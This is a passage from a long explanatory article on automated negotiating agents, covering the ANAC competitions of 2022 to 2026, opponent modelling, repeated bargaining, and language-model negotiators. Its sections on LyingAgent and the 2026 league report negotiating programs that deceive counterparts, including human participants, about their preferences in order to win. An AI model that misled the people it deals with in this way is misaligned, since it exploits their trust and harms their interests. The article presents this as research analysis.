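| 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
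| 7 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

ChargingBoul bids at random within a band around this target, partly to make its strategy harder to detect. Near the end, it lowers m to 0.3 for Boulware opponents to reach a deal, but it makes no such concession to hardliners. *ChargingBoul* explains that hardliners depend on opponents who concede, so over a whole tournament a failed session hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul.

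Other entrants kept different records. DreamTeam109Agent recorded how fast each opponent replied, to guess which offer was the last and accept it. It also stored the share of its own best deals that it would accept from each opponent, and increased this share after sessions that had gone badly. Tjaronchery10Agent made no concessions in its first few meetings with an opponent, and softened slightly if this hadn't worked after three. SuperAgent stored the average utility of the offers it had received in each part of the session, and used these averages as its minimum demands next time.

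### Switching the memory off

Nineteen agents took part in the 2022 league, and eleven of them learned between sessions. In the official results, DreamTeam109Agent came first with an average utility of 0.725 and ChargingBoul second with 0.724 (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023, *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition*). LuckyAgent2022 came last because of a bug in its learning mechanism. Renting later let the agent's designers fix the bug and reran the whole tournament, with 427,500 sessions. The top four agents in the rerun all learn between sessions. ChargingBoul led with 0.739, followed by LuckyAgent2022, DreamTeam109Agent and SuperAgent.

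The eleven learning agents averaged 0.67 and the other eight averaged 0.62. This comparison alone is weak evidence that learning helps, since a team that makes the effort to build a memory may also build a better bidding strategy. Renting therefore ran another tournament in which the software emptied every agent's folder after each session, so that each meeting was like the first. The table lists the eleven learning agents from the largest rise to the largest fall.

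| Agent | Rank without memory | Rank with memory |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | 17 | 3 |
| LearningAgent | 18 | 7 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 4 | 2 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 19 | 17 |
| PinarAgent | 13 | 12 |
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| SuperAgent | 2 | 4 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 9 | 11 |
| AgentFO2 | 5 | 9 |
| SmartAgent | 8 | 19 |

Memory helped some programs a great deal, but nearly as many fell in the ranking as rose. ChargingBoul came first with or without memory, so its lead owes more to its bidding strategy than to its two indices. DreamTeam109Agent's rise is weaker evidence for learning than it looks, because a program can also come to depend on its memory, as Renting points out. A program designed to correct its mistakes over 50 meetings may do badly when every meeting is the first. A simpler program might have done better than 17th without any memory.

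The experiment also disabled every agent's memory at once, so an agent's change in rank reflects its opponents' learning as well as its own. MiCRO, which has no memory, ranked 14th when no agent could learn and 10th when the others could. Isolating the value of one agent's memory would require erasing only that agent's folder.

SmartAgent's performance dropped the most with memory on, and it reached agreement in only 57 percent of its sessions, the lowest rate of any agent. AgentFO2 may have done worse because it set its minimum demand from the utilities it had observed in earlier sessions with the same opponent, and the scenarios in those sessions might have been much easier or harder than the present one. SuperAgent also stored utilities, and its performance dropped slightly.

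The results for individual pairs suggest how DreamTeam109Agent gained so much. Against SmartAgent it earned 0.445, one of the best results any agent achieved against that opponent, while SmartAgent earned 0.921. As one would expect of an agent that becomes more lenient after each failure, DreamTeam109Agent learned to accept poor deals from stubborn opponents. These deals were better than nothing, but the opponents gained much more from them. This also helps to explain why DreamTeam109Agent ranked first in the scenarios with the most opposition, where many other agents failed to agree, and only seventh in those with the least.

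### Longer runs and smaller fields

Fifty meetings may be too few to show the long-run effects of learning. Renting extended the tournament to 1,000 rounds, or 342,000 sessions, and tracked each agent's average over the latest 100 rounds. The averages changed most before about round 400, so the official competition had stopped while many of the learning agents were still changing. After that the averages were fairly steady, but still moved enough to alter the ranking. The agents without memory were more stable throughout, and AgentFO2 did worse as the rounds went on.

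Renting concludes that winning the competition also depended partly on which other agents had entered. Renting used the results of the full tournament to work out which agent would have won in each of the 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 agents. Every agent won at least some groups. ChargingBoul won about 68 percent of the groups it belonged to, while GEAAgent, 18th in the full tournament, won 50 of its more than 260,000 groups.

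### How MiCRO can be tenth and also an equilibrium

An average over the whole field gives every opponent equal weight, although people who had seen the results would be unlikely to keep using the worst programs. Renting therefore considered a game in which two people each choose one of the 19 programs to negotiate for them, and looked for equilibria, where neither person could gain by being the only one to switch programs. The payoffs came from 2,500 sessions for each pairing, including each program against itself, so the equilibria are empirical rather than theoretical results.

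If two people both choose MiCRO, each earns 0.820. If one switched to ChargingBoul, the best alternative against MiCRO, that person would earn only 0.764, so both choosing MiCRO is an equilibrium. If both chose ChargingBoul, the tournament's best agent, each would earn 0.809, but either could earn 0.822 by switching to MiCRO, so this is not an equilibrium.

MiCRO nevertheless came tenth in the tournament, with an average of 0.640. Its results against individual opponents show why:

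| Opponent | ChargingBoul's utility | MiCRO's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiCRO | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| AgentFish | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PinarAgent | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| BIUagent | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| SmartAgent | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The last four opponents in the table, which often failed to reach agreement with anyone, account for about 60 percent of the total gap between ChargingBoul and MiCRO over their 17 common opponents. MiCRO concedes only in reply to new offers, so it runs out of time against an opponent that makes few of them, while ChargingBoul lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. MiCRO also gets less than ChargingBoul from a soft opponent such as AgentFish, which reached agreement in 99.7 percent of its sessions. In a field with many such programs, an agent that adapts to each of them gets more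 on average. In a game where both people choose their programs carefully, nobody picks ProcrastinAgent, so MiCRO's weakness against it does not affect the result.

Both people choosing SuperAgent, which learns, is also an equilibrium, so MiCRO's equilibrium does not show that learning is useless. Each person gets less in the SuperAgent equilibrium, however, at 0.767. Both results hold only among these 19 programs. If a new program scored more than 0.82 against MiCRO, MiCRO's equilibrium would no longer hold.

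The scenarios may also have suited MiCRO. De Jonge had complained that in many of the older competition domains, two MiCRO agents would reach nearly the ideal deal. In about a third of the random scenarios of 2022, two MiCRO agents would reach exactly the deal with the highest combined utility. But Renting found that all the agents did better in those scenarios, and that excluding those scenarios hardly changed the ranking.

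### Experience from other scenarios and opponents

The 2022 agents could learn only during the tournament, but a designer can also train a program beforehand. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that learned by trial and error to bid in randomly generated scenarios of different sizes. It outperformed simple baseline opponents. When agents from the 2022 league were added to the experiment, its results were much lower against every opponent, including the baselines. The study attributes this mainly to the program's limited ability to learn what kind of opponent it is facing. ChargingBoul earned about 0.96 against it, more than any other agent in the test.

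*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* reports a more successful transfer. The 2020 study trained a program called ANESIA on records of negotiations by AgentGG, an earlier competition entrant. ANESIA learned from these records how high to set its demands and which bidding and acceptance tactics to combine. It then outperformed the agents it had trained on and did well in unfamiliar domains and against unfamiliar opponents.

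### The 2024 league: known preferences, hidden limits

In 2024 the organisers removed most of the uncertainty about preferences by showing each agent its opponent's entire utility function. They withheld only the reservation value, which they challenged entrants to estimate. A chair buyer in this league would know that middle-fast-black is worth 0.5 to the price-first supplier and high-fast-black 0.8, but not whether the supplier's reservation value is 0.3 or 0.6. If it is 0.3, the supplier should eventually accept middle-fast-black, which gives the buyer 0.85. If it is 0.6, the buyer has to offer high-fast-black and gets only 0.7.

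An agent that knows its opponent's utility function can calculate exactly how much the opponent has conceded, but it still has to guess how the concessions will continue. Suppose the supplier opens with a bid worth 1.0 to itself, and halfway through the session its bids are worth 0.9. They will fall to 0.6 by the deadline if its concessions grow with the square of the time, but to 0.2 if they grow with the cube. An earlier bid could help only slightly to distinguish the two, because a quarter of the way through, the supplier would have been at 0.975 in the first case and 0.988 in the second.

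According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, CARCAgent estimated the limit by fitting curves to the opponent's bids, NayesianNice used Bayesian learning, and AgentRenting2024 used neural networks. But most of the 21 teams had their programs hold firm until the last moment, because the rules did not penalise delay. When an opponent does this, its bids show only that its limit is no higher than the worst deal it has proposed.

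Shochan won on both its own results and how close its deals came to the one with the largest Nash product. It adapted to the opponent's behaviour and the type of scenario. When a concession would help the opponent more than it hurt Shochan, it conceded gradually to look for common ground instead of waiting for the deadline.

ANAC (2024) published scores for the ten finalists. All ten scored between 0.83 and 0.88 for closeness to the Nash deal, while their individual scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. CARCAgent ranked second on the Nash measure but eighth on individual score. These results suggest that full knowledge of the utility functions helped the finalists find efficient deals, but they evidently differed more in how well they judged how long to hold out.

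In the competition's supply-chain league, simulated factories trade with one another day after day, which gives the agents many chances to learn about their partners. Several of the 2024 entrants modelled their opponents, but the winners of both tracks relied instead on their knowledge of the domain, for example by limiting the penalties they incurred for buying too much or too little. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report the same pattern in 2025.

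### Carrying over deals instead of knowledge

In the main league of 2025, one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn and earned a reward for the combination of deals it made. In one scenario, a job hunter bargains with a series of employers over salary and office days, and keeps only the best offer. If the first employer agrees to terms worth 0.7 to the job hunter, that deal becomes the job hunter's reservation value in all later talks. The deal from the earlier session matters more than anything the job hunter may have learned about employers.

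Agents could also plan for future deals. RUFL built a tree of possible future agreements, to a limited depth, and estimated their probabilities. SAC Agent ignored future deals and used reinforcement learning to set the speed of its concessions. The two tied for first place, so planning for future deals gave RUFL no clear advantage. For 2026 the organisers announced a league in which agents would again negotiate with a single opponent and would also earn points for misleading it.

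## Opponents who hide or misstate their preferences, 1988 to 2026

A supplier that expects to sell to the same buyer again has a reason to hide the lowest price it would accept, because the buyer can use anything the supplier reveals in later negotiations.

### What accepting an offer gives away

For example, a buyer might value a chair at €100 and think the supplier's reservation price is €60 with probability 0.7 and €80 with probability 0.3. If there is only one order, the buyer does best to offer €60, and a low-cost supplier, whose reservation price is €60, may as well accept.

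Now suppose the buyer orders one chair in January and another in February, and makes a single offer each time. The supplier's limit stays the same, and both sides treat a euro in February as worth €0.90 in January. The buyer might offer €65 in January, expecting a low-cost supplier to accept and a high-cost one to refuse. In February it would offer €60 to a supplier that had accepted and €80 to one that had refused. But a low-cost supplier that anticipates this will refuse too, because accepting earns it €5 in January and nothing in February, while refusing earns it €20 in February, worth €18 in January.

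The buyer therefore has to offer €78 in January to get a low-cost supplier to reveal itself. The buyer's expected gain is then 0.7 × 22 = €15.40 in January and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = €34 in February, for a total of €46 at January values. If the buyer offered €80 in January, either supplier would accept and the buyer would learn nothing, for a total of 20 + 0.9 × 28 = €45.20. Paying to learn the supplier's limit therefore leaves the buyer only €0.80 better off on average.

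In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1988) analysed the mirror image of this problem, where the buyer's valuation is private and trade gradually reveals it. They point out that the parties may be unable to commit not to exploit what they learn. In the chair example, the buyer would like to make such a commitment. If it could commit to offering €60 in both months whatever happened, a low-cost supplier would gain nothing by refusing, and the buyer's expected gain would be 0.7 × 40 × 1.9 = €53.20.

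A written contract may not be enough. If the supplier refused in January, the buyer would conclude that the supplier's limit was €80, and both would gain by abandoning the contract and trading at €90. A low-cost supplier could refuse in the hope of getting that price. Hart and Tirole therefore study long-term contracts that the parties can renegotiate, as well as a series of short-term ones.

A low-cost supplier gains more from hiding its cost when more months remain. If it passes for a high-cost supplier in the first of three months, it can expect a price of €80 in each of the other two, and the profit from those two months is worth €34.20 in January. No January price below €80 would earn it that much, and a high-cost supplier would also accept €80. The buyer therefore cannot be sure of telling the two apart at any price.

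Schmidt (1993), in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game*, proved a general result of this kind. A seller with private costs can credibly threaten to refuse any price below its highest possible cost until the very end of the game, if its discount factor δ is above 0.5. The chair example suggests why the threshold exists. A low-cost supplier that reveals itself by selling below €80 earns less than €20 once. If it holds out, it earns €20 a month from the following month on, which over a long series is worth 20 · δ / (1 − δ), or more than €20 whenever δ is above 0.5.

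Economists call this the ratchet effect, from the way a factory that beats its target one year gets a harder one the next. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a principal who sets an agent's incentives in the first period and revises them in the second. They found that no first-period scheme leads agents of each ability to behave differently from all the others, so the principal cannot fully sort them by ability.

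Some suppliers will reveal a low limit anyway. In the last month, a supplier has no later sales to protect. An impatient supplier puts little weight on later sales, so with δ at 0.3, a low-cost supplier facing two months would accept €66 in January. A supplier that sees only a 30 percent chance of a second order is in much the same position. An anonymous supplier also has no incentive to hide its limit, because the buyer cannot connect this month's supplier with last month's.

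### Passing off a false profile

In these models the only secret is a limit on price. When there are several issues, a negotiator can also mislead the other side about its priorities. Suppose the price-first supplier estimates the buyer's profile and proposes the deal with the largest Nash product. The table shows the supplier's proposal for different beliefs about the buyer's weights for price, delivery and colour.

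| Buyer's weights, as the supplier sees them | Deal proposed | Buyer's true utility | Supplier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 (the truth) | High-fast-black | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Equal | High-fast-black | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Middle-fast-black | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Low-slow-black | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The buyer gains 0.15 by falsely claiming weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A supplier who believes this thinks high-fast-black is worth only 0.4 to the buyer, which gives a product of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Middle-fast-black has a higher product, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it becomes the deal. The supplier loses 0.3, and the total utility falls from 1.5 to 1.35, though this is only a rough sign of waste because the two utility scales have no common unit. Middle-fast-black is still on the Pareto frontier, so the lie mainly shifts value from the supplier to the buyer.

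A bigger lie leaves both sides worse off than honesty would. If the buyer seems to care about almost nothing but price, the supplier offers a low price with slow delivery. Simply hiding its weights gains the buyer nothing in this example, because a supplier who assumes equal weights proposes the same deal as one who knows the real weights.

Two moderate lies can do as much harm as one large one. Suppose the buyer claims weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The supplier claims to care mostly about delivery, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, hoping the buyer will pay more for speed. The deal with the largest product of claimed utilities is low-slow-black, at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Under their true preferences, this deal gives the buyer 0.5 and the supplier 0.4, when they could have had 0.7 and 0.8.

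The buyer also has to make the lie convincing. If the parties exchange only bids, it has to bid as a price-first buyer would, and such a buyer would offer low-slow-black as willingly as middle-fast-black. This carries a risk that lying in words does not, because the supplier might accept low-slow-black, which would leave the buyer worse off than if it had been honest.

In a monthly relationship, the buyer has to keep up the pretence, and it has more to lose if the supplier finds out. If an order is cancelled, the buyer loses the 0.7 it could have had honestly, which is nearly five months of gains from lying. The lie also fails if the supplier's reservation value is above 0.5, because the supplier will then not propose middle-fast-black, whatever it thinks the buyer wants.

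### Revealing a little at a time

A negotiator can tell part of the truth instead of disclosing everything or lying. In Jonker and colleagues' car sale, disclosing a single weight brought nearly all the available joint gain, provided the other side used it to guess the rest. In *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, Peled, Gal and Kraus studied when an agent should disclose information to people.

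They used a board game in which two players each try to reach a goal square. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Each player starts with 16 chips but cannot reach the goal without some of the other's, and neither can see what the other holds. The game lasts up to five rounds. In each round, both players may first reveal some of their chips, and then they take turns proposing exchanges. A player can offer only chips it has already revealed, and the software does not allow false claims. A player earns 60 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, and loses 10 for each square short of the goal.

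Peled and colleagues' agent, MERN, predicts what a person will reveal, propose and accept. They trained it on 97 earlier games, and its predictions of each kind of behaviour were right about 70 percent of the time. MERN uses these predictions to look two steps ahead, estimates its final score from that point, and chooses what to reveal or propose based on the estimate.

MERN averaged 102 points in 24 games with people. The people who played it averaged 86, and both averages were higher than the 64 points people averaged when playing each other. MERN reached the goal in 96 percent of its games, compared with 60 percent for people.

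MERN revealed its chips gradually, and its early proposals were demanding. In the first round, it once offered five chips for eight, which would have left it with 115 points and the person with 25. Its proposals became generous in the fifth round, when one would have given it 80 points and the person 125. People accepted only 19 percent of MERN's proposals, compared with 36 percent of those from other people. But 78 percent of MERN's proposals were on the Pareto frontier, compared with 17 percent of those people made to each other.

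The agent's timing depended on the length of the games it was trained on. When Peled and colleagues cut the game to two rounds without retraining MERN, it averaged only 64 points, while people averaged 33. They then retrained it on two-round segments of the five-round game records. Its average rose to 84, and it made its generous offer in the second round if the person had refused the first offer.

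Peled and colleagues consider gradual disclosure an important part of MERN's strategy, but they did not test a version that revealed everything at once. MERN's success may therefore owe more to its predictions and its hard bargaining. Disclosure was also safer in this game than it usually is, because each player could see from the board which colours the other needed, and the only secret was what each had to trade.

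### Lying to people

Most negotiators can claim anything about their preferences, and one entrant in the first human-agent league, held in 2017, took advantage of this. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* that each program negotiated with 25 people recruited online. Each person had one ten-minute session with one program. The two sides divided four kinds of item, in quantities of 3, 2, 6 and 3. Both gained the most from the kind with six items, but they valued the two kinds with three items differently. They could exchange offers, statements about their preferences and displays of emotion.

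LyingAgent, from the University of Southern California, told what negotiation researchers call the fixed-pie lie. It claimed to want the same things as the person, so when it gave up items that mattered to the person but were nearly worthless to itself, it seemed to be making a sacrifice and could ask for something valuable in return. Thompson and Hastie found that most people already expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, which makes this lie easy to believe.

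LyingAgent earned the most points of any entrant, averaging 9.64 more than an honest baseline program named Pinocchio. Agent Cena, which opened by demanding 90 percent of the value and made aggressive remarks, beat the baseline by 6.86 points. The difference between Cena and LyingAgent was not statistically significant, so the results do not show that lying works better than other kinds of pressure.

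When LyingAgent made many offers, it did better if the person had stated many preferences and much worse if the person had stated few. Mell and colleagues found this pattern after the fact in only 21 sessions, so it is weak evidence. But it makes sense, because an agent needs to know which items the person values to lie well about which ones it wants. The people themselves seldom lied about their preferences, although the rules allowed it.

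In a single ten-minute session, the person has no time to discover the lie and retaliate. The 2019 human-agent league came closer to a lasting relationship by having each person negotiate with the same program three times in a row, for up to seven minutes each time. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, warn that an aggressive strategy that works in the first negotiation may backfire so badly by the last that it is the wrong choice overall. They also report that earlier leagues showed a trade-off between an agent's score and how much people liked it.

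The two most successful agents of 2019, Draft and Dona, asked people about their preferences. Draft required people to describe their preferences in a set order, and Dona told them to answer its questions with the emoji buttons. People mostly complied. The organisers then decided to fix the interface in advance for the next competition. The 2019 results suggest that people will disclose a good deal to a program they are about to negotiate with again, but do not show how people respond once they learn that a program has lied to them.

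### A competition that pays for misleading the opponent

In 2026 the main league for programs made deception part of the task. Its rules, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), explain the idea with a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, and Bart's order is the reverse. If they are honest, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they would split the apples. But if Anna knows that Bart loves bananas, she can tell the same lie as LyingAgent and pretend that she loves them too. She then gives him the bananas as a compromise and keeps both the cherries and the apples.

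An agent's score has two parts. The first is its advantage, the utility of the deal minus its reservation value, rescaled so that its best possible deal counts as 1. The second is a share of one extra point, which the two agents divide according to how well each has estimated the other's preferences. For agents A and B,

score of A = advantage of A + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

Here τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B's utility function. The organisers calculate it from Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and true utilities, which compares the number of pairs of deals that A orders correctly with the number it orders incorrectly. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore raise its share of the extra point either by misleading its opponent or by estimating its opponent's utilities more accurately. An agent that produces no estimate gets none of the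 point.

The chair example shows how much each part is worth. Suppose the buyer has estimated the supplier's profile perfectly, so the buyer's τ is 1.

| What the supplier believes about the buyer | Supplier's accuracy, τ | Buyer's share of the point |
|---|---|---|
| The true weights | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| A ranking unrelated to the truth | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Nothing, because it has no model | 0 | 1.00 |

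A supplier who believes the false weights still ranks most pairs of deals correctly, so the lie raises the buyer's share by only 0.04. If the supplier then proposes middle-fast-black, the lie also raises the buyer's utility by 0.15. The buyer's score then rises from 1.20 to 1.39, mostly because of the better deal.

If the buyer could make the supplier's model no better than guessing, the buyer would gain 0.17 of the extra point. The deception would not be worthwhile if the buyer lost more than 0.17 in the deal itself, and it would lose 0.7 if the negotiation failed. The extra point is the same size however the agents divide it, so deception cannot raise their combined score, but a bad deal can lower it.

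ANAC did not let agents save anything between negotiations, even though they met the same opponents several times. An agent therefore had no reason to worry that an opponent would use what it revealed in later negotiations, but the extra point gave it a different reason to hide its preferences. The competition ended in August 2026 at a conference in Bremen. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 agents in the official tournament.

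### Which lies a predictable domain allows

Anna's lie works because Bart cannot guess which fruit she likes. A chair buyer could not pretend to prefer high prices, because the supplier gives that possibility a prior probability close to zero and, by Bayes' rule, would need very strong evidence to believe it. On a predictable issue, a negotiator can lie about how much the issue matters to it, but not about whether it prefers higher or lower values.

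Colour is less predictable, so the buyer could claim to prefer silver, intending to accept black as a favour. But if the supplier believed the lie, it would calculate a product of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for high-fast-silver and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for high-fast-black. It would then propose silver, and both sides would lose 0.2. A lie about an unpredictable issue is easy to believe, but it is risky if the liar does not know what the other side wants.

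Experience of a domain can also make false weights harder to pass off. A bid that price-first buyers make 80 percent of the time and delivery-first buyers 20 percent takes a supplier from even odds to a probability of 0.8 that the buyer is price-first. If three-quarters of the supplier's past customers had put delivery first, the same bid would take the probability only to

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57.

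The buyer would need a second misleading bid to get it above 0.8, and each such bid is one that the supplier might accept.

A supplier who suspects a lie can also ignore the bids and rely on what it knows about buyers in general. If it knows how the buyer orders the values on each issue and assumes equal weights, its τ is 0.94, compared with 0.84 if it believes the false weights. It also goes back to proposing high-fast-black, which is worth 0.8 to the supplier, instead of a deal worth 0.5. But if the buyer is telling the truth and its weights really are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this offer is worth only 0.4 to the buyer, compared with 0.7 for the deal the supplier would have proposed if it had believed the bids.

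## Language models as negotiators, 2023 to 2026

Most of the programs in the earlier sections could read only bids, and their only prior information about suppliers was what a designer had built in or what they had learned from past sessions. A language model can start with a rough estimate of what suppliers, house sellers and job candidates usually want, because its training text includes a great deal about them. It can also read what the other side says, such as a supplier's remark that delivery is flexible but there is little room to move on price.

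Early studies mostly concerned price. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), Yao Fu and colleagues had models bargain over a single item in 2023, with another model giving feedback, and some of the models got better prices over successive rounds. Later experiments added more issues, so the models also had to work out the other side's priorities.

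### General knowledge as an untested domain model

A language model's general knowledge serves as a domain model that nobody designed. Its expectations about an opponent's preferences are presumably reliable on a predictable issue such as price, but could be wrong on colour. A designer can inspect the similarity functions in Trade-Off or the prior in a Bayesian learner, but can only infer a language model's assumptions from its answers and bids.

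When a model lacks evidence about its opponent, it may also fall back on its own preferences instead of a typical opponent's. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts, using models from two unnamed families. When asked which of five issues mattered most to the other side, the models were right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

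Li, Chen and colleagues then showed the same transcripts to a reader that had taken no part in the talks but had a private table of points. The reader correctly named a party's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its table matched that party's priorities, and 51.6 percent of the time when its table reversed them. The transcripts were identical, so the 15-point gap came from the reader's own interests. A chair buyer with this bias who cares most about delivery would tend to think that the supplier does too.

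Stereotypes had less effect. Describing the other party as senior instead of junior did not change how often the reader identified that party's top priority, but it raised the estimated reservation value by 1.1 points out of 100. The reader's stated confidence did little to reveal errors, averaging 0.54 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. Only one model served as the reader, so the size of these effects may differ in other models.

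The negotiators reached a deal 96.2 percent of the time, but in 76.6 percent of the deals they missed the best option on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. If they had picked at random from the packages both sides would accept, they would have missed it about as often, 75.2 percent of the time. The human pairs in Thompson's simulation missed shared interests less often, though the tasks differed.

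### Using what the opponent says

A program can use a language model only to read, and leave the estimating to Bayes' rule. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, published such a method in April 2026. It keeps Hindriks and Tykhonov's list of possible profiles and their way of scoring bids, and adds evidence from statements:

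1. GPT-4.1 turns each statement into a signal with a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options. The stance is an attitude such as "prefer" or "oppose".
2. For each profile on the list, the method computes how likely a party with that profile would be to send the signal. If the signal favours one issue, this is the issue's share of the total weight.
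3. The method multiplies this likelihood by the likelihood of the bid and by the profile's previous probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In symbols, for a profile h,

P(h | bid, statement) ∝ P(bid | h) · P(statement | h) · P(h)

Suppose the chair supplier opens with high-slow-black and says that price matters to it. The opening bid still fits both types equally well. But the price-first supplier gives price a weight of 0.6 and the delivery-first supplier gives it 0.2, so the price-first supplier is three times as likely to make the statement. The probability that the supplier is price-first therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75 before it has made any concession.

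Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. Suppose the supplier is really delivery-first, despite its claim about price, and its next bid is middle-slow-black, a natural concession for that type. With the pace of concession and spread assumed in the earlier examples, the probability of price-first falls only to 0.59. If the supplier repeats its claim with the bid, the probability rises to 0.81, because the rule counts the repetition as new evidence. Konishi and colleagues suggest that a later version could give less weight to statements that do not fit the bids.

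They tested the method on a negotiation about building a sports facility, one of the games that Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. Six parties had to settle five issues, and only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. GPT-4.1 played every party, in 500 runs per method. The table shows the error in the leading party's estimates and how often all six parties agreed.

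| Source of the estimates | Mean squared error | Full agreement, only the leader estimates | Full agreement, everyone estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids and statements | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Bids only | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| Asking GPT-4.1 for the scores | 163 | 40% | 32% |

With no explicit estimates at all, the parties agreed 37 percent of the time.

Adding statements reduced the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from 13.7 points to 12.6. The squared error fell from 324 to 201 for the environmental party but rose from 112 to 159 for the mayor. Statements made no real difference to agreement when only the leader used them. When every party used them, full agreement was more common than with bids alone, but agreement among at least five parties fell slightly, from 92 percent to 89.

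Asking GPT-4.1 directly was almost as accurate on average, but it led to far fewer agreements when every party relied on it. Konishi and colleagues think their method did better because its errors were more even across the parties. The difference looks too small to explain the result, since the errors for individual parties ranged from 99 to 217 with their method and from 96 to 238 with direct questions. They report errors only for the leader's estimates, so the other parties' estimates may have been worse.

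### Knowing the other side's priorities without profiting from them

Cosentino and colleagues removed most of the inference from the task by telling the negotiators what the other side wanted. In their main experiment, published in May 2026, Qwen3-235B-A22B played both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. The domain was partly predictable. Buyers always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one, but each side's favourite model or colour was random.

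An informed agent received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, but not their exact weights. It also received advice, such as to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations. A utility of 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
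|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain from the information. If these averages leave out failed talks, as they do in the companion experiment described below, the informed seller did even worse. Counting each failure as 0 would lower the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and remove the buyer's gain.

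Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that Qwen3 wrote before each offer to find out whether the agents had misunderstood the information or failed to use it. They used a language model to extract every belief about the other side from this reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got the direction right. Accuracy among informed buyers passed 0.7 by the middle of the talks. Informed sellers were also much more accurate than uninformed ones, though they improved more slowly.

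They then compared each offer with the one before, checking whether the agent had moved towards what it believed the other side wanted and whether the same move had brought it closer to its own top priorities. Sellers tended to give buyers what they believed buyers wanted, while buyers tended to hold back. When agents conceded, they usually got no closer to their own priorities or moved further from them. In the two conditions where only one side was informed, the informed side got the least in return for its concessions.

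The measure of an agent's own gain is crude because it averages the changes on the top priorities without weighting them by importance. For example, a chair buyer might have weights of 0.6 for price, 0.2 for delivery and 0.2 for colour. If the buyer moves from middle-fast-black to low-slow-black, its utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The measure still shows a loss, because price moved only halfway in the buyer's favour while delivery moved all the way against it.

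The final deals are better evidence that the sellers conceded too much. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model or the warranty, the buyer got its preferred option in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a higher price in return. Their average price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer conceded instead. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

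Information did make the deals less wasteful. In the companion experiment, informing both sides reduced the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. Cosentino and colleagues also required some agents to plan what to give up and what to ask for in return before every offer. Among informed agents, this brought deals no closer to the frontier, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories to take the allowance back, so two individually sensible plans made no progress together.

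DeepSeek-R1-671B gave similar results. When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The sellers may have conceded readily partly because the instructions told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal above its reservation value was better than none. Both models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

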